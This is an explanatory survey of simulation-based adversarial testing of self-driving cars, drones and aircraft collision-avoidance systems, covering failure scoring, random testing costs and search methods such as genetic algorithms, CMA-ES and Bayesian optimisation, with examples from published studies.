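# Adversarial testing of self-driving cars and aircraft controllers in simulation: fixed test settings versus adversaries that act at every step

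## How a driving or flight controller is tested in simulation

Adversarial testing is a search for the conditions in which a self-driving car, an autopilot or an aircraft collision-avoidance system fails. Engineers connect the controller to a simulator, and a search algorithm varies the surroundings (the wind, sensor errors, the movements of other vehicles) until the simulated car crashes or two simulated aircraft come too close to each other. Trials on real roads or in the air can be dangerous while a controller is under development. A mature controller also fails so rarely that ordinary driving or flying may never show how it fails.

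In some methods, an algorithm chooses all the conditions before a simulated run begins, such as the weather, the starting positions and a script for the other traffic. In others, an adversary picks a new disturbance at every time step during the run, such as a gust or a swerve by a neighbouring car. The test set-up is the same for both.

### The parts of a test

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides a test into several parts. The system under test is the controller, or the complete driving or flight system, whose failures the tester is looking for. The environment is everything around it, including the road or airspace, the weather, the physics, and other road users or aircraft. At each time step, the system under test receives observations (a radar return, a camera image) and responds with an action (a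 steering angle, an instruction to climb), and the simulator computes what happens next. A disturbance is anything in the environment that the tester can vary. An episode is one simulated run, from a starting state to a failure or a time limit, and a safety requirement determines which episodes count as failures.

Most requirements concern the controller and its surroundings together. Corso and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a test vehicle "shall not collide with pedestrians", which nobody can check by examining the vehicle alone. The simulator therefore has to include both the car and the pedestrians, and the quality of the simulated pedestrians matters as much as the car's.

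In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), an independent planning program drives the car under test in the nuPlan simulator. A diffusion model, a kind of generative neural network, drives one adversary vehicle. Background cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for how drivers keep their distance, and pedestrians and other non-vehicles repeat recorded movements. Only the adversary vehicle's behaviour is a disturbance in the sense used here, because the search controls only that vehicle.

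In aviation, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (*Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing, in simulated encounters between two or three aircraft. They looked for near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment.

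### Black boxes and proofs

Nearly all the methods in this field treat the system under test as a black box, meaning that the tester runs and observes it without using its internal workings. Sometimes the tester has no access to those workings. Lee and colleagues had the collision-avoidance system only as a compiled program, whose internal memory they could not read. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), who test ship controllers with the same methods in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that some suppliers conceal their designs to protect proprietary information. In other cases the tester has the full design but cannot analyse it. Corso and colleagues note that researchers can prove properties of small neural networks by analysing their weights, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this.

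The alternative to testing is formal verification, which builds a mathematical model of the system and proves that the requirement holds for every possible disturbance. According to Sitorus and colleagues, verification covers all possible parameters and inputs, whereas testing checks only a chosen subset. One verification technique is model checking, which examines all the states and paths of the model. Another is automated theorem proving, which derives the requirement from a logical description. If it finds no proof, we still don't know whether the requirement holds.

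Verification is complete but hard to scale to large systems. Lee and colleagues observe that applications often have to simplify the model or cover only part of the system, so the proof may be about something rather different from the software that will fly. Black-box testing runs the actual software in a detailed simulator. Any failure it finds is a concrete episode that an engineer can replay, but finding none shows only that no failure turned up in the simulations it ran.

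### Settings fixed in advance and disturbances chosen at each step

In a fixed-parameter search, the algorithm chooses every setting before the episode starts. It then runs the episode and uses the result to choose the settings for the next one. A step-wise adversary chooses a disturbance at each time step.

Fixed settings differ from adversaries that act at every step in when the algorithm makes its choices, so a fixed setting can still describe something that changes over time. *ARCH-COMP 2021* (Ernst et al., 2021), the report of a competition between failure-finding tools, describes one standard format in which an input signal is piecewise constant with a set number of equally spaced control points. For example, five numbers could give the speed of a leading car over 50 seconds, with each number holding for ten seconds. The car speeds up and slows down, but this is still fixed-parameter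 search because the algorithm picked all five numbers before the start.

Ding, Xu and colleagues make almost the same distinction for self-driving cars in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (2022). They separate methods that set the initial conditions or supply a whole trajectory at the start from methods that build a policy to control other road users step by step. The first group has few parameters to search over and needs little computing, while the second is much more flexible but also more complex. At the time of the survey, most published work on moving traffic used the step-by-step approach.

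Disturbances can also be open loop or closed loop. Open-loop disturbances don't depend on how the episode unfolds, so a scripted cyclist crosses at the fourth second whether or not the car has already braked. Closed-loop disturbances respond to what happens, and the cyclist might wait until the car has started to turn. Fixed-parameter search is open loop in its simplest form, and step-wise adversaries are usually closed loop. However, a fixed script may contain a trigger, such as one that makes the cyclist set off when the car is 20 metres away. The cyclist then responds to the car, although the algorithm chose the distance in advance.

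If the simulator and the controller are deterministic, a sufficiently detailed fixed script can reproduce every failure that a closed-loop adversary can reach. A tester can record the disturbances that the adversary chose in one episode and replay them to get the same crash. Any advantage of the closed-loop adversary must therefore come from finding failures sooner, or from still producing them when the starting state, the controller or some random element in the simulator changes.

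The driving literature uses these terms differently. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on camera-based driving systems, uses "open loop" for comparing a system's predicted path with recorded expert driving, and "closed loop" for letting the system drive in a live simulation. By that definition, every test described here is closed loop. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) separates "static" scenarios, which mainly affect perception, from "dynamic" ones, which control surrounding vehicles, so a fully scripted car would count as dynamic.

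Most step-wise adversaries use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make better decisions by trial and error. At each step the learner receives a description of the situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The simulator then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. Over many episodes, the learner adjusts its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to increase the total reward. In adversarial testing, the learner's actions are disturbances rather than driving decisions, and the reward is high when the system under test fails. The car or aircraft is part of the learner's environment. The standard theory assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. This assumption often fails for black boxes because part of the state is hidden, so Sitorus and colleagues give their adversary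 a neural network that retains information from earlier observations.

### Three tasks

A tester can use the same simulator to answer three different questions. Here x stands for all the disturbances in one episode, either a short list of settings or a sequence x₁, x₂, … with one entry per time step. The resulting episode is f(x), and ψ is the set of episodes that satisfy the requirement. The formulas come from Corso and colleagues.

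Falsification is the search for any disturbance that makes the system violate its requirement:

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

Falsification needs only one counterexample and no estimate of how often the disturbance occurs. This makes it the easiest of the three to set up, but also makes its results the hardest to interpret. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds that common falsification methods usually cover only a limited portion of the possible failures.

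Most-likely failure analysis requires a model of the environment, p(x), which gives the probability of each disturbance. Among all the failures, it looks for the one with the highest probability:

maximise p(x) over all x with f(x) ∉ ψ

Lee and colleagues explain the need to search for the most likely failure with an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. Such a collision is always possible and no driver could avoid it, so a plain falsifier may return it repeatedly, and the engineers learn nothing. If the disturbances at different steps are independent, the probability of the whole sequence, p(x), is the product of the probabilities at each step, and the most likely failure can be one that looks dramatic. In an episode of ten steps, a failure that needs one disturbance of probability 0.001 and nine of probability 0.5 has a probability of about 2 in a million. A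 failure that needs ten disturbances of probability 0.1 each has a probability of 1 in 10 billion, although no single step is very unusual. Adaptive stress testing (AST) is the best-known method for finding the most likely failure.

The third task is to estimate how often the system fails:

P(failure) = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}]

The expression inside the brackets equals 1 if the episode is a failure and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over disturbances drawn from p(x). Regulators deciding whether to accept a system need this failure probability more than an example of any single crash. It is also the hardest to obtain, and much of the work on it uses importance sampling, which samples dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for the oversampling.

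The most likely failure and the failure probability are both only as accurate as the model p(x). Engineers build this model from expert judgement or recorded data, and recorded data are scarcest for the rare events that cause accidents.

### From a requirement to a score

A search algorithm learns little if each episode is only labeled "safe" or "failed". If the first thousand episodes are all safe, the labels don't show which ones came close to failure, so the algorithm needs a score. *Black Box Safety Validation*, a plain-language account of the field from Stanford AI Lab, names two common ones. Miss distance is a physical measure, such as the smallest gap between two vehicles during the episode. The robustness value is more general. It measures how far an episode stayed from violating a requirement, and it is negative if a violation occurred.

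To compute a robustness value, the tester first writes the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Let h be the horizontal distance between two aircraft in feet and v the vertical distance. The rule against near mid-air collisions then reads:

□ ¬(h < 500 ∧ v < 100)

The square means "at all times", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The horizontal distance must never be under 500 feet while the vertical distance is under 100 feet.

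A fixed recipe converts the formula into a number. At any moment the aircraft have a horizontal margin of h − 500 and a vertical margin of v − 100. One positive margin is enough for safety, so the larger of the two counts. The rule must hold at all times, so the worst moment decides the score of the whole episode:

robustness = minimum over time of max(h − 500, v − 100)

If the aircraft are 800 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet vertically at their worst moment, the margins are 300 and 50, and the robustness value is 300. If they come within 400 feet horizontally and 60 feet vertically, the margins are −100 and −40, and the robustness value is −40, which means an NMAC occurred. Software can calculate robustness values for much longer formulas. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes one such tool.

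Corso and colleagues point out a weakness in this recipe, which is that variables with large values dominate the score. For example, two aircraft that pass 600 feet apart at the same altitude get a robustness value of 100. If one instead passes 190 feet directly above the other, the value is 90. A search algorithm would treat the second encounter as more dangerous, even though the first pair was only a fifth outside the horizontal limit and the second pair had nearly twice the vertical limit. Dividing each margin by its own threshold gives 0.2 and 0.9, which reverses the order. This rescaling is easy for two distances with obvious thresholds, but harder when a requirement mixes speeds, angles and temperatures whose ranges the tester does not know beforehand. The robustness value can also change abruptly as the disturbances change, which makes it awkward to optimise. It also contains no information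 about probability, so an episode with a very low score may depend on weather that never occurs.

### Why random testing is slow

The simplest test draws disturbances at random from p(x), runs the episodes and counts the failures. It needs no score or search algorithm, and with enough runs it gives an accurate estimate of the failure rate, but the number of runs needed can be very large.

If the controller fails with probability p in each run, the chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. A tester who has seen no failures and wants to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p needs this chance to be at most 5%. Solving (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05 gives N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is very nearly 3/p for small p.

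*Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a 2018 DeepMind study by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, gives an example to which this rule can be applied. A car maker decides that one accident in which its car is at fault outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving, so the car must fail less than once in 100 million miles. If each mile counts as one run, p is 1 in 100 million, and the rule requires 300 million runs without a failure. After only 100 million runs, a car exactly at the limit would still have a 37% chance of a clean record. Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder bound that Corso and colleagues quote, would require about 18 million billion runs for the same confidence, because it does not use the exact probability of seeing zero failures.

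How long 300 million runs take depends on the simulator. In *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025), one full simulation of a drone up to the point of a known fault takes over 24 seconds, so 300 million runs would take one computer about 228 years, or a thousand computers about 12 weeks. The paper also describes a simplified substitute model that finishes a run in under half a second, which would cut the time on one computer to less than five years. The results apply only to the version of the controller that was tested, so engineers would strictly have to repeat all the runs after any change to the software.

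Uesato and colleagues measured how many fewer test episodes a directed search needs than random testing to find a failure. They trained five driving agents in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and counted any collision with a wall as a failure. On randomly chosen tracks, the median agent needed 1,000 episodes to produce one failure. When a neural network chose the tracks it predicted would be difficult, the median was 5. Random testing took 2.7 hours, while the directed search took about a minute, plus five minutes to train the predictor. For a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, the medians were 110,000 episodes with random testing and 33 with the predictor. By the 3/p rule, random testing would need 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fall at least once, more than its training had used. The predictor learned from earlier, weaker versions of the same agents, so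 a reduction this large depends on the finished agent failing in similar ways.

That search chose only the track or the starting pose, so it was a fixed-parameter search over a modest number of possibilities. Five settings with 10 possible values each give 100,000 combinations, and at 24 seconds per run, one computer could test them all in four weeks. The number is far larger when disturbances can change at every step. If two disturbances, such as a gust and a sensor error, each take one of 10 values at each of 50 time steps, there are 100 possibilities per step and 100⁵⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible episodes, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Doubling the length of the episode squares that number. A script with a few control points falls in between. With five control points for each of the same two disturbances, there are 10¹⁰ combinations.

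A step-wise adversary can use a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next disturbance, instead of working through 10¹⁰⁰ sequences one by one. The rule can be far more compact than a list of all the sequences it might produce. Corso and colleagues consider policies easier to optimise than complete sequences for this reason, and better suited to long episodes. They also warn that reinforcement learning may need a great many episodes and that its training procedures are complex and sometimes brittle.

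## Searching over settings fixed before the run: the algorithms and their use on aircraft

When a tester fixes every setting in advance, the simulator works like a function that takes a list of settings and returns a score. An optimiser looks for the list with the lowest score, usually a robustness value or a miss distance, and stops when it finds a failure or runs out of time. The optimiser doesn't need to read the simulator's internal state or pause an episode, so Corso and colleagues recommend this approach when that state is unavailable for technical or privacy reasons.

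The search is difficult because the scores usually have many local minima. A local minimum is a list of settings that scores lower than all its neighbours, although settings elsewhere may score far lower. An optimiser that only makes small improvements stops there, perhaps without having found a failure. The common optimisers escape local minima in different ways and need very different numbers of episodes.

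### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of tests and breeds new tests from the ones that came closest to a failure. Suppose an autopilot is landing a drone, and each test contains two sensor faults. A fault has three parts: which sensor fails, when it fails (in seconds from the start) and how badly (the error as a percentage). The score is the drone's smallest distance in metres from the edge of its permitted approach path, and it is negative if the drone leaves the path. Four random tests might give these invented results:

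| Test | First fault | Second fault | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | altimeter, 10 s, 20% | gyroscope, 40 s, 10% | 12 m |
| B | airspeed, 25 s, 60% | compass, 30 s, 5% | 4 m |
| C | gyroscope, 5 s, 30% | compass, 50 s, 40% | 15 m |
| D | compass, 15 s, 10% | altimeter, 35 s, 50% | 6 m |

The algorithm first selects parents. It draws A and B at random and keeps B, which has the lower score, then draws C and D and keeps D. The parents then swap parts, a step called crossover. One child gets B's airspeed fault and D's altimeter fault, and the other gets the two compass faults. Mutation then makes a small random change, such as moving the first child's altimeter fault from 35 seconds to 28. The simulator runs both children. In the first child's run, the drone has a bad airspeed reading and a bad altitude reading at almost the same time, and the test scores −2 metres, a failure. The second child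 is harmless and scores 14. The children replace A and C, the two weakest tests, and the next generation begins.

This search took six episodes because each of the two important faults had already lowered the score of the test it was in. If neither fault had any effect without the other, B and D would have scored no better than the rest, and the algorithm would have been no more likely to combine them than any other pair. On a problem like that, a genetic algorithm does little better than random testing.

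How the tester encodes the faults also matters. Barltrop, Clement and colleagues (2010), in *Automated Test Case Selection for Flight Systems using Genetic Algorithms*, tested the software that detects and handles faults on NASA's Dawn spacecraft. They described each test by four whole numbers, for the mission phase, the area of the spacecraft, the type of fault and a further detail of the fault. The meaning of each number depends on the ones before it. During launch, for example, the science instruments are off and cannot fail, so changing the phase may leave an impossible fault. The algorithm then has to redraw the later numbers at random, so a small mutation can produce an unrelated test. To limit this, the team made the later numbers mutate much more often than the earlier ones.

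Each Dawn test took about two hours on a hardware testbed, which allowed about 360 tests a month, or 24 generations of 15 tests. To choose each parent, the team took the best of a group of about five tests. An older method makes a test's chance of selection proportional to its score, but it works badly when one test scores ten times as high as the others, because copies of that test soon fill the population. The team also lowered the scores of tests that resembled many others, to keep the population varied, because a standard genetic algorithm converges on a single answer and testers want to find all the flaws.

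Dawn's engineers had already tested every case in a restricted set of faults, so Barltrop and colleagues could replay the search on known results. Over 1,000 replays, the genetic algorithm matched random selection for the first 15 tests, which it also chose at random, and then found the four worst cases sooner. A new campaign on the testbed was less conclusive because a problem with the testbed kept ending runs. The team completed 94 scenarios in two weeks instead of the 1,000 it had planned for three months.

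Those 94 scenarios pointed to three groups of apparent flaws, and the team traced two of them to its own evaluation scripts. One script scored the radio link wrongly, and another was too strict about the spacecraft's angle to the sun. The third group, in which the spacecraft broke operating rules or skipped configuration steps, was still under investigation. Because this kind of search looks for bad scores, it finds mistakes in the scoring as readily as mistakes in the controller. Some results also changed when the team repeated a test, so it reran the suspicious ones.

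### Fault sets and flight paths at the US Navy's laboratories

Researchers have used genetic algorithms to test vehicle controllers since the early 1990s. *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms* (Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong, 1993) describes work at the US Naval Research Laboratory on software controllers for autonomous vehicles. The algorithm chose combinations of faults, injected them in a vehicle simulator and used the controller's performance to choose the next combinations. The researchers used it to find a minimal set of faults that degrades the vehicle's performance and a maximal set that the controller can tolerate without a significant loss of performance.

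A controller might tolerate 15 simultaneous faults in minor sensors and still fail when two particular sensors go wrong together, so the two answers describe different aspects of its robustness. An engineer would use the small set of faults to decide what to repair or duplicate, and the large set to see how much redundancy the vehicle already has.

A genetic algorithm doesn't prove that either set is the best possible. Suppose there are 20 faults, each either present or absent, which makes about a million combinations. If the search finds three faults that together degrade the controller, testing the 20 single faults and the 190 pairs would show whether a smaller set exists. If it finds a tolerable set of 15, showing that no larger set is tolerable would mean checking 6,196 sets. Once each fault also has a starting time and a severity, exhaustive checks are no longer possible, and "smallest"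 only means the smallest found so far.

The algorithm that Schultz and his colleagues used to search over faults can also search over the movements of another aircraft. In *The Use of Genetic Algorithms for Flight Test and Evaluation* (1994), Davies, McMaster and Stark reported experiments at the Naval Air Warfare Center in Patuxent River, Maryland. They wanted difficult test cases for software such as the Pilot's Associate, a set of expert systems meant to help fighter pilots in combat. Their algorithm evolved the complete flight path of a hostile interceptor approaching a fighter escort. Each path was a list of thrust, roll, pitch and yaw values at successive times, fixed before the flight.

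The first score was the distance between the aircraft. The search converged quickly, but some of its paths went below ground. The team then added realistic limits on speed and other quantities, and later a reward for getting within two miles of the target and inside a 60-degree cone from which the interceptor could shoot it down. The algorithm never found the cone in the time available. It settled in local minima, and according to Davies and colleagues it spent its time learning that the interceptor had to approach the target, rather than how to approach it well. The cone was a small region in a very large space, and nearby paths gave little indication of where it was. The team also ran the search on a Macintosh II desktop computer, which made longer runs impractical.

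They also compared ways to replace old tests with new ones. Replacing the weakest tests, as in the landing example above, made the search converge quickly but narrowed it. Replacing tests at random sometimes discarded good ones, though in one experiment the solutions changed drastically near the end of the run and improved. For testing without time pressure, they recommended large populations with random or complete replacement. They also advised testers to choose a representation that cannot encode impossible flights, such as underground paths, so that the algorithm doesn't waste evaluations rejecting them.

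Genetic algorithms are still used for this purpose. Hickey and Vlahopoulos (2026), in *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, apply one to autonomous ground vehicles and search over driving scenarios and injected faults together. They argue that scripted scenarios and physical trials may miss rare failures that occur only with a precise combination of inputs. Corso and colleagues note that genetic algorithms are not guaranteed to converge and rely largely on rules of thumb, but can work well when there are very many possible inputs. They give the example of testing software that several aircraft use to detect and avoid one another.

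### Simulated annealing and CMA-ES

Simulated annealing works with one test at a time. It starts from a list of settings x with score c(x), makes a random change to get a new list x′, and runs the episode. If the new score is lower, the search moves to x′. If it is higher, the search may still move there, with probability

exp(−β(c(x′) − c(x)))

The number β starts small and grows during the search. Suppose the current test has a score of 30 and the new one has a worse score of 40. With β = 0.1, the search accepts the new test 37% of the time, so early on it can climb out of a local minimum. With β = 0.5, it accepts the same step only 0.7% of the time and has nearly settled. The search gets stuck near its current test if β grows too quickly and wastes episodes if β grows too slowly.

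A suitable β also depends on the units of the score. If those scores were in metres and the tester converted them to feet, the difference of 10 would become about 33, and the chance of acceptance at β = 0.1 would fall from 37% to 4%.

A random change may also push a setting, such as wind speed or error size, outside the limits the tester has set. Corso and colleagues describe a remedy called hit-and-run, which picks a random direction, works out how far it can go in that direction without breaking any limit, and picks a point within that range. One tightly limited setting can make every step tiny, so a later version chooses the step size separately for each setting.

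CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, learns which directions are worth searching. It draws a batch of tests from a bell-shaped cloud of points around a centre m:

x = m + σ · N(0, C)

Here N(0, C) is a random draw from a multidimensional normal distribution, σ sets the overall size of the cloud, and the matrix C sets its shape. The algorithm runs the batch, ranks the tests by score and moves the centre towards the best ones. It then stretches the cloud in the directions where the best tests lay and adjusts its size.

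Suppose a gust upsets a landing only if its strength matches its timing, and weaker gusts must arrive later. On a graph of strength against time, the dangerous gusts lie along a narrow diagonal. An optimiser that changes one setting at a time keeps stepping off this diagonal, whereas CMA-ES gradually stretches its cloud of sampled tests along it. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the tests by score, so converting the score from metres to feet does not affect the search.

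CMA-ES needs settings on a continuous numerical scale. It can adjust the size and starting time of a fault, but the choice between an altimeter and a compass has no natural order, and a genetic algorithm handles such choices more easily. The matrix has 55 separate entries for 10 settings and 5,050 for 100, and the algorithm has to estimate all of them from the tests it runs. If every test in a batch gets the same score, the ranking contains no information and the cloud drifts at random. Even when the search succeeds, the cloud shrinks around a single failure, so testers usually restart the search from several places to find others.

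### Bayesian optimisation and the drone at the entryway

The methods above can use thousands of episodes, which is too many if each takes minutes or hours. Bayesian optimisation saves episodes by doing more calculation between them. It fits a surrogate model, a fast-running statistical approximation of the simulator, to all the results so far. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar scores. For any untested list of settings, it predicts a score with a margin of uncertainty that grows with distance from the settings already tested.

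A second formula uses these predictions to choose the next test. This is often the lower confidence bound, the predicted score minus a multiple κ of the uncertainty, and the algorithm runs the test with the lowest bound. Suppose one test has a predicted score of 20 with an uncertainty of 2, and another has a predicted score of 35 with an uncertainty of 12. With κ = 1 the bounds are 18 and 23, so the algorithm runs the first test. With κ = 2 they are 16 and 11, so it runs the second, about which it has much less information. After each episode the algorithm updates the surrogate and chooses again. The surrogate can also account for randomness in the simulator by treating each score as a noisy measurement.

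Real test ranges have even more reason to choose their tests carefully. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017) report in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* that US military ranges can run only a very limited number of live tests. Their planning tool uses Gaussian processes to look for performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario changes the outcome. Engineers can learn more from tests on either side of such a boundary than from another test deep inside a region of certain failure.

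Gaussian processes become impractical with many settings or many test results. In the standard method, the computing time grows with the cube of the number of tests, so going from 100 tests to 1,000 makes each update about 1,000 times slower. Corso and colleagues describe two remedies. One keeps a rough model of the whole space and fits separate, finer models to promising regions. The other projects a long list of settings onto a much shorter one and searches over that. Neither helps much if the score jumps suddenly, for example when the controller switches to an emergency mode, because the surrogate still predicts a gradual change.

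A surrogate can also be wrong because it was trained on a different system. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) starts with a surrogate trained in advance and corrects it during testing. It retrains the neural network when there are many new results, and only reweights the network's predictions when there are few. These corrections consistently made the search for failures more efficient in experiments on tasks and systems of varying complexity.

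Betts and Petty (2016), in *Automated Search-Based Robustness Testing for Autonomous Vehicle Software*, compared a genetic algorithm, surrogate-based optimisation and random sampling on a simulated uncrewed aircraft that had to fly through an entryway. Each test consisted of the aircraft's initial conditions and a sequence of faults. They call random sampling the most commonly used method. They also ran every combination of settings, which gave the correct answer against which they could judge the other three methods.

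Betts and Petty used two measures: how well each method found the single most challenging test, and how challenging its best 50 tests were on average. Both search methods beat random sampling on both measures. The second measure is closer to what engineers need, since they want more than one failure to study. But it doesn't measure variety, so 50 versions of the same gust-and-sensor failure could score higher than 50 different, slightly milder failures.

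This comparison is unusually trustworthy because the authors knew the true worst case from the complete run. But it was only possible on a problem small enough to test exhaustively. On larger problems, where a search is most useful, nobody can check how much worse the true worst case is than the one the optimiser found.

### Describing a whole signal by a few numbers

Faults and starting positions can be listed directly, but a gust or a pilot's throttle movement is a continuous signal. Falsification tools such as S-TaLiRo and Breach turn the signal into a list using control points, like the five speeds that described a leading car in the previous section. The user supplies a simulator, a requirement in temporal logic, a range for each input and a number of control points. The tool picks a value for each point and fills in the signal between them with constant steps or a smoother curve. It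 runs the episode, computes the robustness value and gives the list to an optimiser as a vector. It repeats this until the robustness value is negative or the budget is used up. According to Corso and colleagues, falsification software has used CMA-ES without modification, along with a version of the Nelder–Mead method, which moves a small cluster of test points towards lower robustness values and restarts elsewhere.

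The number of control points limits which failures the search can find. With a point every 10 seconds, a wind that rises and falls as fast as possible completes one cycle every 20 seconds. The search therefore cannot find a dangerous oscillation that only gusts every four seconds would excite. A point every two seconds would make that failure reachable, but a one-minute flight would then need about 30 numbers for each input instead of six, which makes the search far larger. Corso and colleagues describe a method that also searches over the number of points. An outer search uses simulated annealing to choose how many points the signal has, and an inner search looks for the worst signal with that many. This improved the results on some falsification problems.

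Most of these optimisers ignore the order of the control points, although neighbouring points in time are related. Ant-colony optimisation is an exception. It divides the possible values at each time into cells and builds a signal as a path from cell to cell. After each episode with a low score, the algorithm marks the cells on that path, and later paths are more likely to pass through marked cells. A dangerous combination of two successive gusts can therefore recur in later tests.

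Some researchers compute a separate robustness value for each quantity, instead of rescaling the quantities, to keep those with large values from dominating the score. A second algorithm then chooses which robustness value the optimiser should work on next, based on which has produced the most progress.

A single failing signal may not tell an engineer much, because it contains dozens of numbers and perhaps only two of them matter. Corso and Kochenderfer proposed searching for a description of failures instead, such as "the altimeter reads at least 30% too high at some time in the first ten seconds". They write the description φ as a formula in temporal logic and look for one that satisfies

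x ∈ φ ⟹ c(x) < ε

In words, every disturbance that fits the description makes the score fall below the failure threshold ε. A form of genetic algorithm combines and mutates the formulas and scores each one by the average result of disturbances that fit it. An engineer can read the resulting formula directly, but the method must generate many disturbances that fit each candidate, which is difficult in general.

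### Obstacles placed before a drone takes off

Much of the recent work on drones searches over the layout of obstacles. In the drone-testing contests at the Search-Based and Fuzz Testing workshop, each entrant's program places box-shaped obstacles near a simulated drone's route before take-off and tries to make the drone crash or pass too close to one. Six numbers define a box standing on the ground: length, width, height, two coordinates and an angle. Three boxes need 18 numbers, and with only ten possible values for each, there are 10¹⁸ layouts. Some layouts are useless as tests because a row of boxes with no gap would stop any drone.

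An optimiser may also find layouts that no drone is likely to meet. Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella (2023) point out that simulated tests may not represent what drones encounter in the field. Their tool, Surrealist, therefore starts from the log of a real flight and generates simulated tests similar to it. It may miss failures that occur in conditions far from any recorded flight.

Surrealist simulates each candidate test several times to score it, so the search takes a lot of computation. *Reducing Simulation Overhead in UAV/Drone Test Generation Using Surrogate Models*, a student project proposal from the University of Bern, describes training a surrogate model on the tests already run to predict the scores of new ones, so that fewer need simulating. Preliminary experiments suggested that this could greatly reduce the amount of simulation without making the search less effective.

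*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) looks for failures when a small drone changes mode, for instance when an emergency routine starts or control passes between the software and a human. Its tool, SaFUZZ, takes sequences of events from realistic missions and varies their timing and the surrounding conditions. A command that is harmless in steady flight may be dangerous during a change of mode, and a search over obstacle positions alone would not test for that.

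Fixed obstacles also cannot represent a person or an animal that moves as the drone lands. *GARL* (2023), which tests drones that land on visual markers, warns that static environments and predefined paths may miss failures caused by such moving objects. Methods that choose movements during the flight could find these failures, but they need too much training for a limited budget. GARL therefore combines a genetic algorithm with reinforcement learning, aiming to find varied and realistic landing failures within a practical budget.

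## Searching over weather, roads and scripted traffic for self-driving cars

A self-driving car has to cope with weather, bends, pedestrians and other drivers. The tester has to express these as numbers before an optimiser can search over them.

### Turning a street into a list of settings

Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, tested an automated emergency braking system, which uses a camera to recognise pedestrians and brakes to avoid hitting them. The work comes from Lionel Briand's group at the University of Luxembourg and its industrial partner IEE. Each test has nine settings, two of which give the pedestrian's position:

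| Setting | Values the search can choose |
|---|---|
| Rain or snow | none, or one of four grades of either |
| Fog | none, or one of five shades |
| Visibility | 10 to 300 metres, in steps of 10 |
| Road shape | straight, a bend with a radius of 5 to 40 metres, or a ramp 4 to 12 metres high |
| Car's starting speed | 1 to 90 km/h |
| Pedestrian's speed | 1 to 18 km/h |
| Pedestrian's starting position | two coordinates in metres |
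| Pedestrian's direction | an angle in degrees |

The pedestrian walks in a straight line, so a position, a direction and a speed describe the whole walk. Other simulators offer further settings. In CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, users set the sun's height as an angle and the density of fog as a percentage.

Some settings restrict others. Without fog, visibility must be 300 metres, so when a mutation changes the fog, the algorithm picks a new visibility to match. The shape of the road determines where the pedestrian can start. The weather, visibility and road settings alone have 11,242 valid combinations. One simulation takes 1.2 minutes on average, so running each combination once, with a single choice of speeds and pedestrian position, would take more than nine days.

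Searching over weather is only useful if weather affects the controller's sensors in the simulator. Zhong, Kaiser and Ray (2021), in *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles*, left weather and lighting out of their tests of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo relies mostly on lidar, a laser scanner, and in their simulator rain and darkness had no effect on lidar.

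### Dangerous regions instead of single crashes

Briand's group called a test critical if the pedestrian came within 50 centimetres of the car's field of view, the system detected a pedestrian with more than 50% certainty, and the car still hit the pedestrian at more than 30 km/h.

These conditions give three scores in different units, so the group used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that compares tests on each score separately instead of adding the scores up. It ranks one test above another only if the first is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. It would keep both a crash at 50 km/h with 60% certainty and one at 40 km/h with 90% certainty if their third scores were equal.

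The group combined this search with a decision tree, which splits the tests by one setting at a time. After 1,200 tests, 21% of them critical, the tree's first split was by road. On bends with a radius of at least 10 metres, 41% of the tests were critical, compared with 2% on all other roads. On those bends, the share rose to 51% if the pedestrian's direction was below 218.6 degrees, and to 69% if the pedestrian was also moving at 7.2 km/h or faster. Together, these three conditions define a region of the settings.

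The genetic algorithm then searches inside each region where most tests were critical, and the program builds a new tree from all the results. Building the tree needs no extra simulations because it reuses tests the search has already run. After several rounds and 3,367 tests, the tree contained three critical regions, in which 63%, 71% and 83% of the tests were critical. The original region covered 25% of the space of settings, while the new ones covered 2 or 3% each. According to Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, the search found 78% more distinct critical tests than NSGA-II without the trees. The percentages in the tree come from tests the algorithm chose because they looked dangerous, so they don't show how often the system would fail on real bends.

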